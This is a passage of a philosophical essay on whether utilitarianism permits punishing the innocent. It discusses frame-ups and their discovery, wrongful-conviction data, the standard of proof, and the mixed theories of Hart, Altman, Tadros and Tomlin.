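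These averages are probably too high for offenders in general. Police can match DNA from an old crime only to someone whose profile they can obtain, and they hold profiles mainly of people they have arrested for something else. A murderer who never offended again would therefore be much less likely to appear among the 109. The national estimate of 41,000 crimes also depends on the number of wrong-person convictions. At about three further crimes per offender, it would require some 13,000 such convictions a year, and nobody can check that number.

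In a utilitarian calculation, these crimes count against framing only if honest police work would have prevented them. Suppose the sheriff in the mob case has a 20% chance of catching the murderer if he keeps looking and none if he frames somebody. The 109 offenders averaged about 0.4 homicide-related offences each, so framing would add an expected 0.08 of such an offence. That harm is real but small compared with the lives of five hostages. It would matter more in an ordinary investigation with good leads and no mob.

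### Trust after exposure

Bentham's alarm, the fear that spreads through a community when people hear of a harm, has a modern counterpart in research on public opinion. In *Framing innocence*, Norris and Mullinix (2020) tested experimentally how different ways of presenting wrongful convictions change people's views. The University of Kansas' *Public opinion on wrongful convictions swayed by entertainment series, study finds* (2019), which gives the example of *When They See Us*, a television series about five Harlem teenagers falsely accused of a brutal crime, reports their main finding that entertainment programmes about particular cases change opinion more effectively than facts or statistics. *How Wrongful Convictions Shape Public Opinion* (2023) draws on three further surveys, in research covering support for the death penalty and trust in the police and the justice system.

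If stories matter more than numbers, the damage from frame-ups doesn't grow steadily with their number, because one vivid case could do much of it. That helps the utilitarian answer a critic who says that a single discovered frame-up would be too small to hurt the courts. But it also means that the public may hardly react to even a great many wrongful convictions if it knows of them only as a statistic.

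Survey answers are hard to convert into the quantities the utilitarian needs. People who say they trust the courts less may still call the police, testify and serve on juries. In the calculation above, a 1% risk of discovery was decisive only on the assumption that discovery would be as bad as 400 deaths, and nothing in this research supports that figure or any other. The surveys also concern wrongful convictions of every kind, and people might well be more shocked to learn that a sheriff framed a man he knew to be innocent than that a witness made a mistake.

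Some of the distrust may do good. If courts are convicting people on bad evidence, a less trusting public may demand better evidence. A utilitarian therefore has to subtract the value of any resulting reforms from the harm of exposure.

### Lord Denning and the Birmingham Six

In November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The following year a jury convicted six Irishmen of the murders, relying on confessions that the men said the police had beaten out of them and on forensic tests that later proved unreliable. The men sued the police for assault. In January 1980 their case reached the Court of Appeal, where Lord Denning refused to let it continue.

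The legal ground was that the trial court had already rejected the men's account of the beatings, so they could not reopen the question by suing. Denning also said that if they won, it would mean that the police had lied and used violence, that the confessions were involuntary and that the convictions were wrong. He called this "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would say the actions should go no further. The House of Lords agreed in 1981 that the actions should not proceed. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in March 1991, after the six men had spent sixteen years in prison.

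This wasn't necessarily a frame-up in the sense used here, since the police may have believed that the men were guilty. But it reveals a weakness in the argument from discovery. The harm that discovery would do and the chance of discovery are separate numbers in the utilitarian calculation, but Denning treated the size of the harm as a reason not to find out. If officials often think this way, the worse a scandal would be, the less likely it is to come to light, and a utilitarian can't assume that both numbers are high.

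Denning didn't have to be part of any plot either. The earlier estimate of the sheriff's risk counted helpers who might talk, but a frame-up also has helpers who don't know they are helping, such as prosecutors who trust the file and judges who trust the police.

Denning later remarked that there would have been no campaign to free the six if the state had hanged them. He was defending the death penalty, but the remark applies uncomfortably well to the mob case. An executed man can't appeal or write to journalists, and a campaign can no longer free him.

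Exposure did lead to reform. On the day the men were freed, the government announced a royal commission, whose work led to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC). The CCRC has investigated possible miscarriages of justice since 1997. It makes later frame-ups harder to keep hidden, but it came too late to deter anyone in 1974.

### How long wrongful convictions stay hidden

The fullest record of such discoveries is the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of people who were convicted and later officially cleared. By April 2026 it had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to extracts in Levy's *April 14* (2026). The 2025 total will rise as more cases are found.

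Official misconduct played a part in 70 of the 97 cases, or 72%. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reproduces the breakdown, in which a case can appear more than once. Officials withheld evidence that helped the defence in 55 cases, tampered with witnesses in 42 and committed perjury in 30. In ten cases they knowingly allowed someone else to commit perjury.

The Registry's categories don't record what officials believed, so the 72% shouldn't be read as the share of frame-ups. A detective who hides an awkward witness statement often thinks he has the right man and wants to make sure of the conviction. This misconduct can put an innocent person in prison, but the detective hasn't knowingly punished one.

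Ronald Watts, a Chicago police sergeant, and his fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on people, and courts wrongly convicted more than 200 of them. Exonerations of these people made up most of the 105 drug exonerations the Registry recorded in 2022. Reynaldo Guevara, a Chicago detective, and his partner coerced confessions and identifications, and their misconduct led to the wrongful conviction of more than 50 people. Six of them were convicted in 1988 and 1989 over a single murder and cleared only in 2025, after one had died in prison. DNA on the murder weapons matched none of the six.

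Exoneration usually comes long after conviction. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* counted 147 exonerations that year, and Michigan State University (2025) put the time those people had lost in prison at 1,980 years, an average of about thirteen and a half each. The average time from conviction to exoneration must be longer, because some people leave prison years before they are cleared. A Massachusetts court convicted Raymond Gaines of murder in 1976. He left prison in 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2025. By the time such a case ends, many of the officials responsible will have retired or died, so the prospect of exposure deters officials from punishing an innocent person less than a utilitarian would like.

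Discovering a wrongful conviction can also depend on luck. Sherman Townsend went to prison for a home invasion in Minneapolis because a neighbour swore he had seen Townsend running from the house. The two later met in prison, where the neighbour admitted that he had committed the crime and had named Townsend to confuse the police.

Even after a court throws out a conviction, the state may not admit that it punished an innocent person. Elvis Brooks spent 42 years in prison in Louisiana before a prosecutor admitted to withholding fingerprint evidence. Webster (2026), in *He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned*, reports that the state's attorney general still maintains that Brooks is guilty and has opposed 22 of 23 compensation claims by people with vacated convictions. If the public believes her, much of the harm that utilitarians expect when people discover that the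 state has punished the innocent may never happen.

### Why the known cases can't settle the risk

None of these figures shows how likely a frame-up is to be discovered. If researchers know of twenty frame-ups in a state, there may have been twenty-five, in which case 80% were discovered, or two thousand, in which case 1% were. The twenty files would look the same either way. The average wait of thirteen and a half years has the same defect, since it covers only cases that ended in exoneration. According to a 2021 report by the Registry, quoted in the Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Dean Gillispie Wins $45 Million for Wrongful Conviction*, most false convictions are never corrected and so never counted.

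Researchers have tried to estimate the total rate of wrongful conviction by other means, and Sarel cites estimates from 0.016% to 15%. Deliberate frame-ups are only part of that total, and the part officials have tried hardest to hide.

The known cases also come disproportionately from officers who framed many people. Suppose each frame-up has an independent 2% chance of coming to light. An officer who frames one person will probably never be caught, but one who frames 50 has about a 64% chance of at least one exposure, and one who frames 200 has a 98% chance. In practice the chances aren't independent, because when one case collapses, lawyers re-examine the officer's others. The Watts and Guevara cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about habitual framing but very little about a sheriff who frames someone once.

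These indirect harms give utilitarians strong reasons to reject any policy of framing people. The policy would very probably become public, and people would then have grounds to doubt every conviction. Where framing was common, people would have less reason to obey the law, and over many cases the police would miss real offenders they could have caught.

Utilitarian reasons against a single frame-up are weaker. If everyone believes the verdict, deterrence stays the same or improves. The real offender may commit more crimes, but the police might not have caught him anyway. Trust suffers only if people find out, and nobody can say whether the chance of that is nearer to one in a hundred or one in two. A sheriff who could save only five people should treat this ignorance as a reason to refuse, since even a small risk of discovery would outweigh the benefit of framing someone. If a mob would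 otherwise be certain to kill hundreds, his ignorance gives him much less reason to refuse.

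## Legislators and the standard of proof, 1990–2025

Even if every judge and police officer obeys a strict rule against framing anyone, innocent people will still go to prison by mistake. How many do depends partly on the standard of proof, which legislators can set openly. Legislators who reason only from consequences may choose a standard they know will convict more innocent people, because it also prevents more crime.

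### The cost of each mistake

A court can convict an innocent person, which does harm $C$, or acquit a guilty one, which does harm $A$. Let $P$ be the probability, on the evidence, that the defendant is guilty. Convicting him has an expected cost of $(1-P)C$, and acquitting him has an expected cost of $PA$. Convicting does less expected harm when $(1-P)C < PA$, which is the same as

$$P > \frac{C}{C+A}.$$

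In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Walen (2015) derives an equivalent formula and traces it to work by John Kaplan and Alan Cullison in the late 1960s. If a false conviction and a false acquittal are equally bad, the standard of proof is 50%, roughly the standard in civil trials. If a false conviction is twice as bad, the standard is 67%.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this is read as a ratio of harms, $C$ is ten times $A$, and the standard of proof is $10/11$, or about 91%. Suppose a court knows that ten of eleven defendants are guilty but cannot tell which one is innocent. Each is then about 91% likely to be guilty, and on Blackstone's ratio, freeing all eleven does as much harm as convicting all eleven.

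Other writers have preferred different ratios. Walen quotes Maimonides and a remark attributed to Bismarck. Reiman and van den Haag mention Hale and Fletcher in *On the Common Saying that it is Better that Ten Guilty Persons* (1990).

| Writer | Guilty people freed to spare one innocent | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Moses Maimonides | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| George Fletcher (1968) | 20 | 95% |
| William Blackstone | 10 | 91% |
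| Matthew Hale (1694) | 5 | 83% |
| Otto von Bismarck | one-tenth | 9% |

Reiman and van den Haag looked for a systematic defence of Blackstone's maxim and found none. Paley had attacked it in 1785, but most lawyers treated it as a truism.

How much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal doesn't determine how often courts will make each mistake. Suppose two towns both use the 91% standard. The first tries 600 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 400 who are each 50% likely to be. It convicts the 600, of whom 30 are innocent, and frees the 400, of whom 200 are guilty. The second tries 900 people at 95% and 100 at 10%, so it convicts 45 innocent people and frees ten guilty ones. A legislature that wants ten guilty people to escape for every innocent person convicted can't ensure that ratio just by setting the standard at 91%.

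### Smilansky's argument

In *Utilitarianism and the 'Punishment' of the Innocent* (1990), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argued that utilitarians face a general problem because utility might require a state to relax its rules of evidence and knowingly punish many more innocent people. As Byas explains the reasoning, a lower standard of proof puts more criminals in prison and deters others. An innocent person may be much more likely to suffer a crime than a wrongful conviction, so lowering the standard could leave innocent people better off on average even if it made wrongful convictions more common.

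Suppose a legislature lowers the standard of proof from 91% to 75%, and each year courts convict 50 more innocent people while criminals commit 500 fewer serious assaults. If a wrongful conviction is as bad as five serious assaults, the additional convictions do as much harm as 250 assaults, so the reform does more good than harm. The harm would equal the benefit if each conviction were as bad as ten assaults. In a country of ten million people, the reform raises the average person's yearly risk of wrongful conviction by one in 200,000 and lowers their risk of serious assault by one in 20,000.

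This calculation leaves out the guilty people whom the lower standard would also convict. Bentham thought their pain was as much an evil as anyone else's. If each of their convictions also counts as five assaults, the reform must add fewer than 100 convictions in total to be worthwhile. If it convicted 50 more innocent people and 150 more guilty ones, it would do as much harm as 1,000 assaults to prevent 500, and a utilitarian should reject it. But this protects the innocent only because punishment hurts everyone who suffers it, and a reform that prevented 1,500 assaults with the same convictions would pass.

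Walen points out that consequentialists who aren't utilitarians can treat punishing an innocent person as worse in itself than punishing a guilty one. This raises $C$ and therefore the standard of proof. But no matter how high they set $C$, a large enough reduction in crime will outweigh it.

### Why nobody has to keep a secret

Smilansky's example does not depend on secrecy, whereas McCloskey had to stipulate that nobody would discover what his sheriff did. Smilansky's legislators pass a public law, and the police and courts apply it honestly. Everyone knows that some prisoners are innocent, but nobody knows which ones. Van den Haag, in his own part of a joint article with Reiman, observed that Bentham's warning about innocence coming to light applies to innocent people whom officials deliberately convict, but not to those whom a court convicts in good faith on convincing evidence. Convictions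 made in good faith may even add to deterrence.

Several of the earlier replies don't apply to this reform. No official fabricates evidence or acquires a secret power, so Bailey's worry about who would supervise such a power does not arise. The rule is public, as Rawls required of a practice. A rule utilitarian can't object that the reform would fail if everyone accepted it, because the calculation already assumes that the whole legal system follows the new rule.

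It is not clear that this counts as knowingly punishing the innocent. The legislators know roughly how many more innocent people will go to prison, but not who they will be, and no judge convicts anyone she knows to be innocent. Every legislature with criminal courts is in the same position to some degree. According to Byas, Smilansky objects that deciding by a simple cost-benefit calculation is more flippant about the risk of false convictions than respect for innocent people's dignity allows. That seems right if the legislators would accept any number of wrongful convictions for a large enough benefit. But a critic who would also accept some wrongful convictions has to explain how respect for dignity determines how many are acceptable.

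### How low could the standard go?

According to estimates that Walen takes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, someone falsely acquitted of a violent crime commits about seven more violent crimes in the 3.6 years he would otherwise have spent in prison. There is an 11% chance that the seven include a homicide and a 44% chance that they include a rape. Laudan thinks it reasonable to regard the harm to one wrongly imprisoned person as equal to the harm from these seven crimes.

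Walen adds that a wrongful conviction usually also leaves the real offender free to commit seven crimes. This makes $C$ twice $A$ and the standard 67%. But sometimes there is no other offender, as when the only question is whether the defendant killed in self-defence. Assuming that this happens in a quarter of trials, Walen lowers the ratio of $C$ to $A$ to 1.75 and the standard to 64%. He then halves $A$, because Laudan's crime figures are high, other criminals may replace those in prison, and prisoners commit crimes against one another. This raises the ratio to 3.5 and the standard to 78%. Smaller considerations lower the standard to about 75%.

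These figures are rough, and halving one of them moved the result by 14 points. But they show that a consequentialist can reach a standard well below 91% without wild assumptions. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018), Laudan proposes a lower standard for serial offenders only. He says that courts now almost always acquit defendants who are 70% or 80% likely to be guilty, and that this matters more when the defendant is likely to offend repeatedly. However, people with criminal records are also those the police are most likely to suspect by mistake.

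When a false acquittal is worse than a false conviction, the standard of proof falls below 50%. If freeing a guilty terrorist would do four times as much harm as imprisoning an innocent man, then under the formula courts should convict anyone who is more than 20% likely to be guilty. Most defendants just above that threshold would be innocent. Walen thinks that punishment under consequentialism is then "nothing more than a fig leaf" for deterring crime and locking up dangerous people.

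The formula also assumes that convicting an innocent person does no good. Carritt's frame-up showed that it can, since people who believe a verdict may be deterred whether or not it is correct, and Walen acknowledges this possibility in a note. Let $d$ be the value of the crimes that any believable conviction deters, and let $A$ now stand for the other harm that comes from freeing a guilty person. Convicting is better when $PA+d>(1-P)C$, so the standard becomes

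$$P > \frac{C-d}{C+A}.$$

If $C$ is 10 and $A$ is 1, the standard is 91% when $d$ is zero, 45% when $d$ is 5, and zero when $d$ is 10. When the standard is zero, the court should convict whatever the evidence. If a legislature openly adopted such a rule, people would stop believing verdicts and the benefit $d$ would disappear. Publicity therefore puts some limit on how far a utilitarian legislature can lower the standard, but it need not keep the standard near 91%.

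### What utilitarians reply

One reply is that a lower standard would reduce public trust in the courts. Walen includes this among the consequences a legislature must weigh. People want to feel safe from false conviction, and the law loses moral force if they suspect that many prisoners are innocent. But the law may also lose moral force if criminals seem to go unpunished, so concern for trust does not always favour a higher standard. Van den Haag thought a low standard need not undermine the belief that courts are trying to find the guilty, although a standard that people considered irrational would.

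The more traditional reply is that a wrongful conviction usually does more harm than a wrongful acquittal, because it destroys a person's freedom and reputation. Many consequentialists used to defend a high standard of proof this way, as Bystranowski (2017) explains in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*. This argument supports making $C$ large, but it doesn't justify the same high standard for every crime, since $A$ differs greatly between a murderer and a shoplifter.

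Later economists objected that this reply covers only the people in court. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a legislature should also consider how the standard affects people's behavior beforehand. A low standard deters crime, but it also deters innocent activities that might look criminal. For example, a doctor who fears that a jury will take her for a drug dealer may stop prescribing strong painkillers to patients who need them. *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials* (2011) similarly defends a high standard on the ground that innocent people take burdensome precautions to avoid false conviction. Nicita and Rizzolli add that emotions such as indignation may make wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than the usual economic model predicts.

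These arguments give utilitarians good reasons to care about false convictions even when nobody can identify the victims. But in Kaplow's model, raising the standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people whom courts convict, a result Bystranowski calls "quite shocking". Suppose that under a low standard 10,000 doctors prescribe a painkiller, prosecutors charge 100 innocent ones, and juries convict 20 of them. Under a higher standard, 30,000 doctors feel safe enough to prescribe it, prosecutors charge 300 innocent ones, and juries convict 30. Each doctor who prescribes faces a lower risk, yet juries convict ten more innocent doctors. A legislature that only wanted to minimise the number of wrongful convictions might then prefer the lower standard.

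Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, examined the main defences of Blackstone's principle and found none fully persuasive. He argued that the principle may harm defendants and society by reinforcing a failure in the politics of criminal justice, and that this harm could outweigh the principle's benefits, though he admitted that nobody knows how large the harm is. Utilitarians therefore disagree about the standard of proof, and their disagreement is mostly about facts. Neither side argues that a convicted person's innocence matters apart from its effects.

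### How the public weighs the two mistakes

Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, where that cost depends on how bad people think each mistake is.

Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, asked more than 12,000 Americans over seven studies whether false convictions or false acquittals do more harm to society, and offered "equally bad" as an answer. 61% chose that answer, 25% thought false convictions did more harm, and 14% thought false acquittals did. For many years before that, the evidence had seemed to favour Blackstone. Since 1985, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has occasionally asked which is worse, convicting an innocent person or letting a guilty one go free.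 Among those who chose, 74% said that convicting the innocent was worse, but the question did not offer "equally bad" as an answer.

People can easily answer "equally bad" without thinking about the question, so Garrett and Mitchell also asked it in other ways. They told people to imagine that juries make 100 mistakes a year and to divide these between false convictions and false acquittals. The average answer was 39 false convictions and 61 false acquittals, and the most common answer was 50 of each. When they asked how much extra tax people would pay to reduce each kind of mistake, the average was about $69 higher for false convictions, although most people would pay nothing or the same amount for both. On average, people lean towards protecting the innocent, but by much less than ten to one.

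The answers also predict how people judge cases. In one mock trial, everyone saw the same evidence, but 58% of those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. In a real Texas case, a defence lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio. Five agreed and 49 disagreed, though some may have objected to the number in the ratio or to the idea that any mistake is acceptable.

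In a later project by Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues, participants read about a burglary trial in which the defence lawyer either made an ordinary argument or quoted Blackstone's maxim. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, the maxim did not make conviction-prone participants any less willing to convict. The project also found that people's attitudes to convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty influenced whether, as witnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door at night.

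These surveys weaken the utilitarian reply about trust. If most people don't think false convictions are worse than false acquittals, a legislature might lower the standard of proof without causing much alarm. The surveys do not show that people would accept framing anyone, because nobody asked them about it. Asking about harm to society also encourages people to answer as utilitarians. Many respondents may also have overlooked that convicting the wrong person of a real crime leaves the guilty one free, a point the Wilson Center emphasises.

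### Changing the crime instead of the standard

Legislators can achieve much the same result without changing the standard of proof. Bystranowski discusses proxy crimes, acts that do little harm in themselves but suggest that the person has committed some other crime. To prove bribery, prosecutors usually have to show that an official took a gift in return for a favour, and the bargain may be very hard to prove. Many countries therefore forbid officials to accept gifts at all. An official who took a gift and promised nothing is innocent of bribery, but a court can convict her of the lesser offence beyond any doubt.

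She has broken a law, so a judge who punishes only lawbreakers can't protect her, although the law at least gives her fair warning and an easy way to obey. A rule that ties punishment to legal guilt restrains courts but not legislators, who decide what people can be guilty of. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped to protect the innocent by dividing the work of punishment between legislators and courts.

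### Altman's two-tiered theory

In a two-tiered mixed theory, legislators reason from consequences while courts punish only the guilty. Rawls proposed one version, and Hart another in which separate reasons protect the innocent. Matthew Altman's *A Theory of Legal Punishment* (2021) is the most developed recent example. As Byas describes it, Altman holds that the state has two duties, to preserve public order and to express the public's resentment of wrongdoing. Legislators can study a policy's broad effects but know nothing about particular defendants, whereas courts can find out what a defendant did but are badly placed to predict how his sentence will affect the crime rate. Since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, Altman assigns the first duty mainly to legislators and the second mainly to courts.

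Unlike Rawls, Altman holds that judges should punish according to desert because expressing deserved resentment is a duty in its own right, not merely because this is a useful way to run courts. *In Defense of a Mixed Theory of Punishment* (2023) argues that consequences alone can't account for how the law condemns offenders, and that desert alone can't guide a state that must also pursue other values. Altman also rejects the reverse arrangement, with legislators reasoning from desert and judges from consequences. That would bring back the mob case, whereas Altman's judge refuses to hang the man because he is not guilty.

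### Mobs that threaten a legislature

Byas argued in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025 that a mob can simply threaten the legislators instead. He gives two main cases.

In "Political Necessity", the governing party has an excellent criminal policy. The opposition, which is about to win an election by a landslide, wants to ban many harmless activities and replace existing punishments with brutal ones, such as torture, that do more harm than good. Reliable polls show that the governing party can keep power only by introducing some of the brutal punishments itself.

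In "Safer Sacrifice", vigilantes will attack blasphemers unless the state bans blasphemy. The police and the army can't stop them, and some officers sympathise with them. If the legislature passes an unjust blasphemy law that is enforced mostly with fines, the law will satisfy enough of the vigilantes to end the threat.

Legislators who reason only from consequences must introduce the brutal punishments in the first case and ban blasphemy in the second. Byas thinks both decisions are wrong in the same way as hanging the innocent man. In each case, the state sacrifices some people to protect others, lets a threat determine what it ought to do, and turns the criminal law against the public that law is supposed to protect.

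A mixed theorist could say that the legislators must have some other way to win the election or stop the vigilantes. She could also warn that giving in will corrupt the party and encourage more threats, or accept that the legislators should give in. Byas replies that a plain consequentialist can say all of this about the original mob case. If these replies are good enough to defend the mixed theory, they also defend consequentialism, and the mixed theory has no advantage.

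"Political Necessity" is closer to the original case than "Safer Sacrifice" is. In "Safer Sacrifice", the people who pay the fines are largely those the vigilantes would otherwise attack, so the law may benefit the people it wrongs, whereas the man the judge hangs gets nothing in return. Many people who would never hang him might vote for the fines with a fairly clear conscience. In "Political Necessity", the prisoners the state tortures this year may not be the people the opposition would have tortured next year.

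A mixed theorist may also object that neither legislature punishes anyone who is legally innocent. The blasphemer broke a law and could have avoided the fine by keeping quiet, whereas the framed man had no such choice. Byas replies that the legislators could make the law retroactive if that would satisfy the vigilantes, in which case nobody would have had fair warning. He also imagines a country whose constitution forbids any restriction on religious speech. Anyone convicted under a blasphemy law there would in a sense be legally innocent, because the law itself would be illegal.

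In his clearest example, the voters in "Political Necessity" want a much lower standard of proof for certain crimes. The governing party knows that the change would deter nobody and would lead courts to convict many more innocent people, but it will lose the election unless it agrees. Legislators who reason from consequences should then agree. Garrett and Mitchell's surveys make such a demand easier to imagine. The judges in this example frame no one and convict only when the evidence meets the legal standard.

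Altman had suggested that Smilansky's objection does not affect a consequentialism that counts rights violations instead of unhappiness. Byas doubts this, because assaults and murders violate rights too. If lowering the standard of proof violates the rights of 50 wrongly convicted people and prevents 500 assaults, a legislature that wants to minimise violations has a strong reason to lower it. Nozick had made the same point about the sheriff and the mob.

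### Restoring desert as a limit on legislators

The obvious remedy is to forbid legislators, as well as judges, to punish people who don't deserve it. Altman at one point calls himself a negative retributivist and says that desert is a necessary condition for punishing an offender. Byas accepts that this limit might solve the problem but thinks it leaves the mixed theorist with a dilemma.

The limit needs an idea of desert that doesn't depend on law. If people deserve punishment only because they broke a law, legislators can make anyone deserve it by passing one. But mixed theorists often turn to consequences because they doubt that we can measure what wrongdoers deserve apart from the law, and Altman criticises attempts to set sentences by such measurements. If we can't measure desert, legislators can't use it to judge when they have gone too far. If we can, a retributivist can use the same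 measurements to write the whole criminal law, and the mixed theorist loses one of her reasons for rejecting retributivism.

A mixed theorist has a partial reply. It can be obvious that a harmless blasphemer deserves no punishment and that no shoplifter deserves torture, even if it is impossible to say whether a burglar deserves two years in prison or four. A rough idea of desert could therefore rule out the worst laws in both of Byas's cases without specifying a sentence for every crime. It would help less with closer questions, such as how severely to punish vandalism.

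Byas also argues that a theory with this limit is hard to distinguish from retributivism. Desert, or the forfeiture of rights, would determine whom the state may punish and how severely, and legislators would use consequences only to decide when punishing those people is worthwhile. Many retributivists already believe this. Altman could reply that the name of the theory doesn't matter. That is true for an innocent defendant, but not for a utilitarian who adopted the mixed theory to protect the innocent without relying on desert, because desert or forfeiture would now provide that protection.

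Even then, legislators would have to choose a standard of proof, since a ban on undeserved punishment doesn't say how certain a court must be. Walen proposes that desert should also determine which harms and benefits they may weigh in choosing it. On his view, the benefits of deterring crime and locking up criminals can justify punishing someone only once the state has established that he deserves it, so those benefits can't help decide how much proof of desert is enough. Legislators should compare only the harm of punishing an innocent person with the value of giving a guilty one what he deserves. Walen considers that value much smaller, which makes $A$ small and the standard high. Legislators who followed him would have to refuse the reform in the earlier example without counting the 500 assaults, and a utilitarian will ask what they could say to the 500 people assaulted as a result.

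## Protecting the innocent by fairness, liability or fitting censure, 1959–2026

Byas doubted that a mixed theorist could restrain legislators without bringing back desert or something close to it. H. L. A. Hart had hoped that a principle of fairness would be enough. In his 1959 "Prolegomenon", he separated the question of why the state should have punishment at all, which he called its general justifying aim, from that of whom it may punish, which he called distribution. His answer to the first was close to Bentham's. The state punishes to prevent crime, and the suffering of the guilty is a harm. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he called the idea that wickedness and suffering together make something good "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy". On the second question, he held that the state may punish only people who broke the law when they had the normal capacity and a fair opportunity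 to obey it.

### Hart's principle of fair opportunity

The principle sounds retributive because it requires courts to look back at what the defendant did, but it doesn't imply that anyone merits suffering. In an earlier essay, *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart observed that many offences aren't immoral, such as breaking a law that gives the state a monopoly of road transport. Fining a man for running an illegal bus service is fair if he did it knowingly but unfair if he did it by accident or because someone threatened him, and neither judgement depends on whether he is morally guilty.

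Hart gave a starker example in 1959. Nazi laws forbade people to help the sick or destitute of certain racial groups. Those who broke these laws deserved no punishment, yet Hart thought it would have been a further injustice to punish people who had not broken them. Desert can't explain this further injustice, since neither those who broke the laws nor those who hadn't deserved to suffer.

Hart also did not think utility could explain why the law excuses people who act by accident or while insane. Bentham had argued that punishing them is wasteful because the threat of punishment can't influence them. Hart replied that even if it can't, punishing them may still deter others. If the law accepted no excuses, some people who now hope to fake one would obey it. Suppose abolishing the defence of accident would send 20 blameless people to prison each year and prevent 100 serious assaults. The utilitarian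 case for abolishing it could be strong, but Hart would say that the state was sacrificing those 20 people's claim to fair treatment.

He explained the claim by describing the law as a "choosing system", which tells people the penalties for various acts and leaves them to choose. If the law recognized no excuses, a man who stumbled into a stranger could go to prison for assault. People would find it harder to predict whether the state would punish them, and their own choices would have less influence on whether it did. Some would also suffer the penalty without having had whatever satisfaction the crime offers.

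The man in the mob case has used his opportunity to obey the law, and the judge hangs him anyway. This is unfair to him whether or not anyone finds out, so the principle still counts against the hanging in a stipulated case. But according to Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, an introduction to Hart's collected essays, Hart accepted that officials might justifiably punish an innocent person in an extreme case. He objected that utilitarians like the early Rawls would see this as giving up some utility to get more, when the officials would be giving up something of a different kind.

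Gardner thinks this complaint misses Rawls's point about rules. If a justified rule is itself a reason for acting, a judge who breaks it can regret not following that reason, even if the rule and the exception serve the same value. A utilitarian can therefore explain some regret about breaking the rule. But this is regret about breaking a rule that exists for its benefits, whereas Hart wanted to recognize an unfairness to the man punished.

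Whether a utilitarian could adopt Hart's principle depends on why fairness matters. Gardner takes Hart to defend the principle by its good effects on freedom. A consequentialist who values freedom as well as well-being could accept that defence. But promoting freedom would favour a concealed hanging in the mob case, as promoting dominion did, because otherwise five people would lose their freedom instead of one.

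Hart's earlier essay also supports a different reading, on which excuses protect each individual against society's claim to the greatest possible safety from crime. The judge then owes this man fairness and can't withhold it just because five other people would gain more. This protects the innocent better, but a utilitarian who accepted it would no longer judge acts only by the total well-being they produce.

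### What wrongdoers owe, and what anyone may owe

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros tried to derive a limit on punishment from people's duties to each other. His book *The Ends of Harm* (2011) starts from the common objection that deterrence uses the person punished as a means to other people's safety. Tadros agreed that using people this way is usually wrong, but he made an exception for someone who already has an enforceable duty to bear the same harm for the same end. For example, if I could save your life by suffering a few bruises, I ought to do it, and other people may force me to.

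Patrick Tomlin's *Innocence Lost* sets out how Tadros gets from this exception to punishment. An attacker had a duty not to harm his victim. Because he failed in that duty, he owes her the next best thing, protection from future harm, as long as the burden on him is proportionate. If his imprisonment would deter other people from attacking her, he has a duty to undergo it. If it wouldn't protect his own victim, offenders can protect each other's victims, and victims can transfer their claims to their families and fellow citizens. Tadros concluded that the state may punish offenders to deter crime generally, as long as none has to bear more than he has a duty to bear. Their suffering is still bad, and the argument doesn't depend on their deserving it.

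Let $H$ be the harm that the state would do to a person, and let $L$ be the most harm he has a duty to bear for the benefit in question. The state may use him only if

$$H \le L.$$

For a murderer, $L$ may be many years in prison. For a bystander who could save five lives, it may be a broken arm, but most people would say it isn't his life. The judge therefore may not hang the innocent man. This condition doesn't depend on the fear and distrust that a frame-up might cause, so the hanging would still be impermissible without them.

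As Tomlin points out, an act utilitarian can accept the condition too, because he thinks everyone has a duty to bear a harm whenever doing so produces the most good. On his view, the innocent man ought to walk to the gallows, so the judge may take him there. Tadros's theory protects the man through the further claim that innocent people don't have to make such large sacrifices. A utilitarian can't accept that claim without giving up his theory.

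Tadros often wrote as if his theory ruled out punishing the innocent altogether. In Tomlin's counterexample, a group that hates an innocent woman called Ruth threatens to kill a huge number of people in a terrorist attack unless the government imprisons her for a month. If someone must accept bruises to save one life, Ruth surely must accept a month in prison to save so many. The state may then imprison her, and may even frame her if the terrorists will be satisfied only when the public believes she is guilty.

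Tomlin finds that result plausible in an extreme case, but he objects that the theory can't explain how Ruth's punishment differs from that of Sarah, who is serving fifteen years for murder. On the theory, both women suffer because they have a duty to. Tadros also held that a guilty person's suffering is no less bad than an innocent person's. If Sarah's sentence were also one month and prevented an equally terrible attack, his theory would have to treat the two punishments as morally alike.

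Tomlin uses a third case, Beth, to challenge the idea that Sarah and Ruth differ because Sarah chose to commit a crime and Ruth chose nothing. Beth volunteers for a month in prison after terrorists demand that the state punish any innocent person. After a week she changes her mind, but the terrorists will attack if the state releases her. Like Sarah, Beth now has a duty to stay in prison because of her own choice, yet her position still seems quite different from Sarah's.

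Tomlin therefore brings in rights. Sarah has forfeited her right against this punishment, so the state doesn't act against any right when it imprisons her. Ruth still has hers, and the state *infringes* it by imprisoning her, meaning that it acts against the right with sufficient justification. If it imprisoned her for a small benefit, it would *violate* the right. This explains why the state should compensate Ruth once the danger has passed but owes Sarah nothing.

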